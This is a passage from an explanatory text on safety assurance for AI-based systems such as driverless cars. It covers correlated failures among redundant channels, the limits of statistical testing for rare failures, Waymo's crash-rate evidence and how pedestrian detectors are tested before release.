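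Suppose two channels each miss one object in 1,000 on average, but all the misses fall in the 1 percent of situations, such as heavy spray at night, where each channel misses one in ten. In those situations, both channels miss one object in 100. Overall, both miss one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million given by multiplying their average miss rates. If one channel has missed an object, the situation must be one of the difficult ones, so the other channel's chance of missing it is one in ten instead of one in 1,000.

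The second channel still makes misses ten times rarer, as long as the car brakes when either channel detects something. But the car then also brakes for false alarms from either channel. With three such channels, the car can instead brake only when at least two detect something. A false alarm from one channel alone then doesn't make it brake, but it fails to brake whenever at least two channels miss the object. The probability of this is 3θ² − 2θ³, which is 2.8 percent in the hard situations and 2.8 in 10,000 overall.

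Adding voters improves reliability less than it would if versions failed independently. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, about 99 percent of inputs cause no version to fail, and the hardest inputs cause a tenth of versions to fail. Reaching a failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, but five would have been enough if failures were independent. On an input that causes 60 percent of versions to fail, each additional pair of voters makes a wrong result more likely.

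The model describes an average over many possible pairs of channels, and a particular pair may do better. For example, two channels that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. The model also assumes that both channels come from the same population, but a camera and a lidar have different weaknesses. With separate difficulty functions, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which is small if the situations that are hard for one channel are not especially hard for the other. Diversity therefore helps most when designers choose channels with different weaknesses, and having separate teams build them is not enough.

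### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

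Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the experiment. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

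Some of the shared faults came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result at limited precision. Others missed that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that the specification was not to blame for any of the common faults they examined.

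Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's originators, and several of his former students disputed the findings for years. Knight and Leveson quote their main objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the student programmers had developed the programs casually and tested them too little, and that a three-program system should not count as failed if two programs gave different wrong answers. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

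Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that the UCLA team had not tested for independence, and that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. They also reported that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with 20 programs from four universities. This replication is strong evidence against assuming independence. The objection about different wrong answers matters more for some systems than for others. If the programs controlling a railway signal give three different answers, the signal can turn red, but a flight control system that gets no usable answer has failed.

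The reply also contains good evidence that voting helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million and a vote among three programs failed on about 40, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on only about one input per million, making failures more than 600 times rarer.

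In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the 200-test screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had considered that specification sound.

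The agents wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, but the choice of language made little difference. Shape of Code counted 426 inputs on which Pascal programs failed together, and 424 each for Python and Rust, which suggests that mostly the same inputs caused failures in all three languages.

### Shared errors in neural networks and language models

Learned components running side by side also share errors. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) tests a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from a public driving data set and records which detectors found each object. The table shows the percentage of objects missed. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

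| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 26.6 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 47.9 | 58.3 |
| All | 53.6 | 39.8 | 21.3 | 31.2 |

At every distance, both detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent, and nearly twice as often within 10 metres. The lidar detector still finds most of the nearby objects that the camera detector misses. The sensors have partly different weaknesses. For example, the camera detector alone found 16.8 percent of the traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of the trucks.

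These miss rates come from research detectors, not a working driverless car. An object counted as missed if a detector's box did not overlap the true box enough. The comparison between the last two columns is more informative than the percentages themselves.

For language models, researchers usually measure shared errors with multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer. When two models both miss a question with three wrong options, random choice would make them agree a third of the time, but one pair of related models agreed 97 percent of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models. The last result is worrying for safety engineers because it suggests that as channels improve, a larger fraction of their remaining errors may be shared.

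Voting cannot correct an error that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Weaker models in the group may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but if errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 80 percent of the time would be right 99.6 percent of the time.

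How often two models fail together depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on difficult science questions. In the four pairs it shows, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2.1 to 46.5 percent of the cases where at least one was wrong. Some shared errors may also come from the questions. All four models in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) got the same six of 46 questions wrong, and flawed questions are one of the explanations it considers. Exam questions are very different from road scenes, so these figures don't apply directly to driving.

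### Why tests cannot establish independence

A developer might accept this evidence and still claim that its own channels are independent. It has a strong incentive to do so, because the claim can justify less work on each channel. According to Fenn and colleagues, civil aviation guidance allows a backup to meet a less strict development level than the main function if designers can show sufficient independence. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion that developers could buy programs by mail order from hobbyists if the system voted on the programs' outputs.

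Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and the developer multiplies the two probabilities to claim that both fail together once in 100 million. In a test of a million demands, each channel fails about 100 times, and the developer will almost certainly see no joint failures if the claim is true. But if the real rate of joint failure were one in a million, a hundred times higher than claimed, the developer would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Confirming the claimed rate would take hundreds of millions of demands, and the developer multiplied the probabilities to avoid such a test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability levels such software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make up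 for the missing evidence.

Tests are better at finding dependence than at confirming independence, as the two programming experiments show. Bloomfield and Rushby think tests can also support modest confidence in independence, but they see no strong reason to expect independence, because some circumstances are hard for any system to interpret. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt any test set would have included such an event. They add that hard cases do not seem to become rarer as developers collect more of them.

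### Diversity in front of an assured last line of defence

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use diversity to reduce how often an assured last line of defence has to act, not to support a strong safety claim. In a nuclear plant, the limitation system corrects the control system's lapses while the plant keeps running, so the shutdown system rarely has to act. The control and limitation systems differ in function and construction, but only the shutdown system has to guarantee that the plant meets its safety goals.

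An example with invented numbers shows why this use of diversity is easier to defend. Suppose the control system needs correcting ten times a year, the limitation system succeeds nine times out of ten, and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. The shutdown system then acts about once a year, and an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If the limitation system shares weaknesses with the control system and succeeds only half the time, the shutdown system acts five times a year and the accident rate is five times higher. Overestimating the limitation system this much is a serious error, but the operators would notice the extra shutdowns within a year or two, probably long before an accident. Two channels with no further backup give no such warning, because their first joint failure may cause an accident.

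The calculation still depends on the shutdown system working in the situations where the other two failed. Engineers can make a good case for this if the system is simple enough to verify thoroughly. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a component with no design faults has a θ of zero on every input, so no situation is hard for it. It could still have a hardware fault, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that completing a shutdown may also require expert operators.

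One proposal for driverless cars is to place a second AI system, focused on safety, between the driving AI and conventional emergency functions such as automatic braking. Several existing designs for this second system, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, use the driving AI's local model and so share its blind spots.

A safety system with its own perception could have a simpler task, such as detecting objects without identifying them and keeping the car well clear of them. A channel that never assigned labels could not have lost track of the woman in Tempe the way Uber's software did. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it is hard to show that such a channel is more trustworthy, and that two different models of the road can cause false alarms. For hazards that the emergency functions cannot detect, the car has no equivalent of the reactor's shutdown system, and its safety case has to rely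 on the AI channels not failing together.

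## How much testing can show about rare failures

Developers can't simply multiply the failure rates of separate channels, so they have to find out how often the complete system fails. A reasonably good system will often get through a test without failing. Two short calculations show how much developers can infer from that result.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*), which shrinks as λ grows. To find the rate at which a clean test would have been only a 5 percent chance, set this expression equal to 0.05:

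**e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n**

Under the *rule of three*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* failure-free hours. If the true rate were higher, the system would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of running that long without a failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one system | Time with 1,000 systems |
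|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The figure in the last row is three times the 115,000 years given earlier for the airliner target. The earlier figure was based on a billion hours without a failure, which would support the target with only 63 percent confidence.

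The rule also works for miles, flights or demands on a guard. In the earlier example, the guard and fallback were allowed to fail in at most 3 of every 100,000 dangerous situations. To show that they meet this limit, they would have to handle 100,000 such situations in a row without failing, which is feasible in a simulator.

A system that only just meets its target has a 5 percent chance of passing this test, which allows no failures. It would need a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the target to have a 90 percent chance of passing. Developers therefore need either a much better system than the target requires or a much longer test that allows some failures.

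One failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and three failures raise it to about 7.8/*n*. A single failure therefore makes the required test only about 60 percent longer, although Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical". The bigger problem is that engineers will want to fix the fault that caused the failure, and the failure-free hours before the fix came from a different version of the system.

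### An even chance of the same again

The second calculation predicts how long a clean record will last. It starts from a *flat prior*, which treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible before the test. After *n* clean hours, high rates have become less plausible, and the probability density for each rate λ is *n*e^(−λ*n*). Multiplying this by the chance of surviving another *m* hours at that rate, and adding up over all rates, gives:

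**P(no failure in the next m hours) = ∫₀^∞ n e^(−λn) e^(−λm) dλ = n / (n + m)**

When a system has passed a test without failing and nothing else is known about it, Bloomfield and Rushby give 50 percent as the best available prediction of its chance of running for an equally long period without failing. For a period ten times as long as the test, the chance is 1 in 11. On the same basis, a machine that has run for a year without failing has a 95 percent chance of running for about another 19 days without failing.

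A flat prior is a pessimistic starting point. It gives a rate between one and two failures per hour the same weight as a rate between zero and one, although few engineers would think both equally likely for a system they had built carefully. Sound knowledge of the design can therefore improve the prediction a great deal.

### What has to be true of the tests

Both calculations assume that situations come up in testing as often as they do in real use, that testers can tell success from failure, and that neither the system nor the world changes. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that these conditions are hard to meet even for a target as modest as one failure in 1,000 demands.

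The first assumption is that the test matches the *operational profile*, the range of situations a system meets in use and how often it meets each one. Suppose a car fails on average once in every 1,000 hours of heavy rain and never in other conditions. If it spends 10 percent of its working life in heavy rain, it fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If only 1 percent of the test takes place in heavy rain, the car has a 37 percent chance of completing 100,000 test hours without a failure. The developer would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 per 100,000 hours, when the true rate is 10. If 10 percent of the test had taken place in heavy rain, the car would have had almost no chance of completing it without a failure.

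Testers need to know how common each situation is in service and sample in those proportions, which driving a car around at random does not ensure. Many tests deliberately concentrate on difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but testers cannot use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate from the results unless they know how to reweight them.

Testers also need a reliable way to judge each result, which software engineers call a *test oracle*. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, the true upper bound is twice the calculated one. Crash counts, for example, miss failures that don't cause a collision. HotNews.ro's *Waymo, divizia de mașini autonome a Google, anchetată în urma unui accident*, citing Reuters, reports at least 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles in Austin. Waymo said that none of them led to a collision.

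The last two assumptions are that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A system can change without anyone editing its code, for example when it slowly fills its memory or when attackers learn how to exploit it. Its surroundings change when a city adds a new kind of junction or a company moves its cars to a place with snow. Engineers have to look for these changes by studying the software, the equipment and the test setup, because a clean record from the old conditions can't reveal them.

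### From a mileage calculation to a real fleet

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, made this argument central to the debate over driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the formula behind the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

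Estimating the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. The precision of an estimate depends on how many deaths it includes, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20 percent would need about 96. At the death rate of human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer.

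When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's driverless fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and about 1.3 million miles of testing. The fleet had no fatal crashes, but the rule of three put the upper bound on its fatal crash rate at about 200 times the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving alone to establish safety in terms of deaths before releasing the cars to the public. They thought a few million miles could be enough for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

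A decade later, a fleet has driven about as far as their first calculation required. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the death rate at 11 per billion miles. That is almost exactly the US rate for 2025, so even a record with no deaths would only just show that the cars were no deadlier than average US driving. Showing a rate of at most one death per billion miles would take 3 billion miles without a death.

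Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. It includes them in a category called "serious injury or worse", where it reports 95 percent fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55. These figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. At most three of Waymo's crashes can therefore have been fatal, although it leaves out cases for which it could not get a police report. If all three were fatal, the upper bound on its rate would be about 29 fatal crashes per billion miles.

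The comparison with the national death rate is rough because the national rate counts deaths on all roads, while Waymo's comparison counts crashes on city streets. Waymo's count also ignores fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by the mileage data. Another car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's count would normally include this death even if no driving system could have prevented it.

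### Where the mileage evidence is strong

Injury crashes are common enough to support much firmer conclusions. The table shows Waymo's rates per million miles alongside its estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
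| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The first row implies that Waymo's cars were involved in about 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected for human drivers. The Waymo count is well above the 96 events Kalra and Paddock required for an estimate accurate to within 20 percent. The last row is based on only three crashes, so its 95 percent figure is much less certain than it looks, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

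The human crash rate is harder to estimate than Waymo's. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it a reasonable baseline for judging whether the cars improve on current traffic, but the result does not show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

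A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* reported similar reductions over fewer miles. It compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes.

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and events that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

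The overall reduction varied by city. It was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The analysis depends on the researchers' judgments about which crashes to keep, but it agrees with Waymo on injuries, which is good evidence that Waymo's result does not come only from the company's choices about the data. Most competitors cannot be checked this way because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

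### Can enough mileage replace other safeguards?

A supporter of driverless cars could argue that this evidence makes much of the usual safety work unnecessary. The cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, and we can count crashes without understanding the neural network. Deaths may be too rare to measure directly, but serious injuries and deaths often have the same causes. If deaths have fallen about as much as serious injuries, Waymo's cars are already many times safer than human drivers.

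This argument is fairly strong as a claim about Waymo's overall effect so far, but weaker as a claim about rare failures. A driverless car may have faults that human drivers do not, and these may cause deaths without causing many minor injuries first. A fault that killed one person every 500 million miles on average would by itself cause twice the allowance of one death per billion miles. Yet there is a 58 percent chance that it would have caused no deaths in 271.3 million miles, and it would not show up in the injury statistics.

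The record also comes from cars that already had safeguards. Waymo tests each new version against acceptance criteria before release, maintains a safety case, and has remote workers who help when a car meets an unusual situation. Its low injury rate reflects all of these safeguards, so it can't show that the cars would be equally safe without some of them. Waymo describes its crash data as a check on the safety case after deployment and does not use it to decide what is safe enough to release.

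Another problem is that most of these miles were driven on public roads, so other road users faced the risk before the evidence was available. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had passed 220 million miles by March 2026, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace, it would take more than 13 years to reach 3 billion miles. A growing fleet would get there sooner, but it would also expose more people if a serious fault remained. The evidence is also limited to the roads where the cars drove, which Quartz notes were all mapped urban roads.

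### What confidence in the design adds

A flat prior ignores everything engineers know about how a system works. Conventional assurance aims to change that prior. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it produces two separate judgments, one about how reliable the system is and one about how confident people should be in that assessment. An engineer might claim that a flight computer has no faults and be 95 percent confident in that claim, which means expecting one such claim in twenty to be wrong.

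*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) combines this confidence with test results. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the system has no faults and so will never fail. The remaining probability, 1 − *p*, covers the possibility that it has faults and fails at some unknown rate λ. After *n* clean hours, the chance of another *m* is:

**[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(n + m))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)]**

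The method is conservative because it uses whatever rate λ gives the most pessimistic prediction, rather than guessing λ. The worst case is a fault rare enough to escape the test but common enough to cause a failure in the longer period that follows. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a much lower one would probably cause no failure afterwards.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, prior confidence is 95 percent, and *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. This is a much better prediction than a flat prior allows. The formula gives these results for different levels of prior confidence.

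| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Chance of another *n* clean hours | Chance of another 10*n* clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | At least 48% | At least 16% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 95% | At least 98.7% | At least 96.4% |

Most of the improvement from 9 percent to 96.4 percent comes from the prior confidence. If engineers are right to be 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, then even before the test it has at least a 95 percent chance of running for any period without failure. The test reduces the worst-case chance of failure over the next 10*n* hours only from 5 percent to 3.6 percent, though over the next *n* hours it reduces it to 1.3 percent.

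The guarantee therefore depends on whether the 95 percent confidence is justified. If the evidence supports only 50 percent confidence, the guaranteed chance of another 10*n* clean hours drops to 60 percent. A clean test does little to expose such overconfidence. For aircraft software, conventional assurance and its long record can justify high confidence.

Learned components lack that support, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the black-box tests developers must use instead provide very low confidence. If a network misses some pedestrians, the probability that it has no faults is effectively zero, so this form of CBI guarantees nothing about it, however long it runs in testing without a failure. CBI is more useful for a simple guard, which engineers may have good reason to believe is free of faults.

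### How one period of service can justify the next

Even with a tenfold multiplier, confidence in a billion hours of service would require 100 million hours of testing, or more than 11,000 years for one system. *Bootstrapping* avoids this by building confidence in stages. A new aircraft type starts with only a few aircraft in service, so its developer first needs confidence in the hours they will fly in the first year. Experience from that year then supports confidence in the next year's hours, when more aircraft will be flying.

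In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first year involves 100,000 hours of operation. With strong prior confidence and the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that year, and ten systems running continuously could complete them in about six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours can support up to a million more. Four such tenfold steps take the total from 100,000 hours to a billion.

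Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Under the flat-prior calculation, a company that knows only that its cars have not yet had a fatal failure has an even chance of avoiding one over the next period of the same length. A company that doubled its total mileage every year, relying on this record alone, would face an even chance of a fatal failure each year. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified confidence in the design, as theirs does.

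He also objects that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree. In the first year, the evidence only has to show that a failure is unlikely within 100,000 hours, while later evidence has to cover much longer periods and so supports a lower estimated failure rate. They argue that this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start, and compare it with the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which operators can start with a tolerable risk and use experience to reduce it.

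The reply works well for aircraft, where the initial confidence has strong support. It is less convincing for a driverless car whose safety depends on learned perception, because the developer has weaker grounds for calling the initial risk tolerable. That risk also falls on pedestrians and other drivers, who did not choose to be early users.

Bootstrapping assumes that service continues without failures, so a failure interrupts the argument. The failure also gives engineers a chance to remove a fault they did not know about. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run. Under the model's assumptions, this holds even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating after engineers discover a fault.

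Waymo's expansion resembles bootstrapping in some ways. The company uses a safety case to justify each release, and it says good results on the road increase its confidence in the process as it moves into new areas. But new cities change the operational profile, and software updates change the system. Waymo combines miles from different software versions because smaller groups would give less precise results. This is sensible for measuring the service's overall effect, but some of those miles are weaker evidence about the current software. If only the 50 million or so miles from April to June 2026 were relevant to that software, then even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 60 per billion miles, more than five times the US rate.

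## What is tested before release, and how

A clean driving record puts an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't reveal where the remaining faults are, and a car has to be reasonably safe before anyone can collect such a record on public roads. Developers therefore test single components first and work up to the finished vehicle. One example is the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its design, test plan and safety case. Radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for pedestrians.

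### The images and who collects them

The company that led SMIRK's training used about 80 percent of its labelled images to train the network and the rest to tune it. It kept all the images from each video sequence in the same group, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a network trained on one would get a misleadingly high score on the next. Engineers from another company, who had taken no part in the training, then led the testing on images that nobody had used during development.

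The National Academies recommend the same separation, and also that the test team write its own data requirements. If the developers never thought of wheelchair users, both their training images and any test images they collect will lack them, and the detector will score well despite the gap. Separate teams did not solve this problem for SMIRK because its images were synthetic, so a good score shows only that the detector recognises the simulator's pedestrians.

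Testers also have to decide what counts as a detection. SMIRK's testers accepted a predicted box if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. In one image, the network found the pedestrian but drew a much too large box. This counted as a false detection, although braking would have been right if the pedestrian was in the car's path, so scores for a component don't translate directly into braking errors.

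### Error rates by scenario

A single error rate can hide the conditions in which a detector is dangerous. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested a newer detector from the same family as SMIRK's on a public set of 10,000 street images. The table shows how many of the people in those images the detector found.

| Conditions | People | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
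| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The overall figure barely reflects how the detector performs in fog. If it had missed all 22 people in the last row, it would still have found 65 percent overall. With so few cases, the true share for fog at dawn or dusk could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent, and the range is wider still if several of the 22 people appeared in the same image. The developer can collect more foggy images or keep the car out of fog. The rates are per image, and a car takes many images as it approaches someone. Its chance of missing a person in every image is lower than its chance of missing them in one, but not as low as multiplying the miss rates would suggest, because whatever hides a person in one image often hides them in the next.

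SMIRK's testers measured performance separately for near and distant pedestrians, for people running, walking or partly outside the image, and for men, women and children. This method singles out a weakness only if testers thought to define a group for it. SMIRK's testers had no group for people pushing bicycles, so their test would not have singled out the problem that Uber's software had in Tempe.

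### Whether the detector's confidence is justified

Detectors attach a confidence score to each box they draw, and developers choose a threshold above which the system treats the box as a pedestrian. A lower threshold means fewer missed people but more false alarms. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448, which kept false detections to about one per 1,000 images on their tuning data. At ten images a second, a car that braked for every detection would brake falsely about once every 100 seconds, which is too often.

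If later components use the score as a probability, it has to be *calibrated*, which means that about 90 percent of the boxes with a score of 90 percent should contain a pedestrian. Testers check this by grouping boxes with similar scores and counting how many are correct. They need comparatively little data, but the data has to resemble the conditions in which the system will be used.

A detector can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in one scenario. Suppose it gives 1,000 boxes a score of 90 percent, and 900 are correct. If 950 of the boxes come from clear weather and 880 of those are correct, then only 20 of the 50 boxes from fog are correct, which is 40 percent. Calibration tests on boxes also don't account for people the detector missed, because it drew no boxes for them.

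### Unfamiliar inputs and conditions

A detector can assign high confidence to something unlike anything in its training data, so developers often add a novelty detector. SMIRK's novelty detector compresses each image by about 97 percent and then rebuilds it. The copy is fairly accurate when the image is similar to the training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unlike that data.

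Testers can test a novelty check on objects left out of its training. They can also train it with more and more kinds of known novelty, measure how its error rate falls, and extrapolate. In SMIRK, the novelty check was so unreliable on close-up images that Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Beyond that distance, once the system rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, so one false novelty alarm could prevent the car from braking for a real pedestrian.

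A car also needs to detect when it has left its operational design domain. Satellite positioning can show that it has left the permitted roads, but detecting fog may require a camera and another learned component. Testers need examples from just outside every boundary of the domain, such as light fog, heavy fog and smoke. They measure how many departures the component catches and how often it stops the car unnecessarily. The National Academies point out that the component's errors can threaten safety, and fog is one of the conditions in which cameras work worst.

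### Misleading cues and hostile changes

The classifier that used snow as evidence of a bear would have done well on any test set with the same pattern. To find such shortcuts, testers change details that should not affect the output. They might place the same pedestrian on a crosswalk and then in the middle of a block. If the detector finds the person only on the crosswalk, it has probably learned to rely on the painted stripes. Explanation tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, can suggest what to change, but testers can still miss shortcuts that nobody suspects.

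Testers also look for small changes to the input that cause large errors. An optimisation program can adjust an image's pixels step by step until the detector fails, and researchers have fooled real-world vision systems with stickers. According to the National Academies, researchers have not raised accuracy under attack much above 70 percent on one standard benchmark. If the program finds no successful attack, a better program may still find one.

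### From the network to the vehicle

After training, engineers often shrink a network to fit the car's computer. They may remove some of its connections or store its numbers less precisely. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the defence and aerospace company Thales, recommends repeating the earlier tests on the final hardware and also measuring memory use, power consumption and the longest time the network can take to produce an output. A car doing 45 mph travels six metres during a 0.3-second delay.

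Whole-system testing usually starts from a catalogue of scenarios that covers the operational design domain. The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are sound. Such agreement is useful but fairly weak evidence, because experiments with independently written programs showed that separate teams often make the same mistakes.

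Even a small catalogue produces too many combinations to run. SMIRK's scenarios vary the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, along with the car's speed, which gives 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues reduced these to 25 with *pairwise testing*, which aims to include every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, at least once. This often works well because many software faults depend on only one or two conditions. But a fault that appears only with a distant child and a fast car depends on three, which the chosen scenarios might never combine.

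Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each of the 25 scenarios covers only one, so at least five pairs are missing. Only one scenario has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car. The researchers may have left out combinations that could not lead to a collision, but they describe the coverage as complete.

The researchers added 13 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids to check for unnecessary braking, and planned to repeat all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10 percent. For each run, they recorded the closest distance between car and pedestrian, when braking began and the speed of any collision. They concluded that synthetic training data is particularly weak for objects that should not trigger braking. Simple simulated shapes poorly represent the range of objects on a real street that could be mistaken for a person.

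### How far to trust a simulator

Simulation lets testers repeat dangerous scenarios without risk to anyone, but the results are useful only if the simulator resembles reality in the ways that affect the outcome. Developers of self-driving cars check this by staging the same scenario on a test track and in the simulator, then comparing when the car first detects a dummy pedestrian, when it starts braking and where it stops.

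Suppose a car detects the dummy at 46 metres on average in the simulator but at 38 metres on the track. At 45 mph, the eight-metre difference gives the simulated car an extra 0.4 seconds, so the simulator could show a safe stop where the real car would hit the dummy. Engineers might add sensor noise to the simulation until the distances match. They then need to compare the two on new scenarios, because a match on the scenarios used for the adjustment is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate on others.

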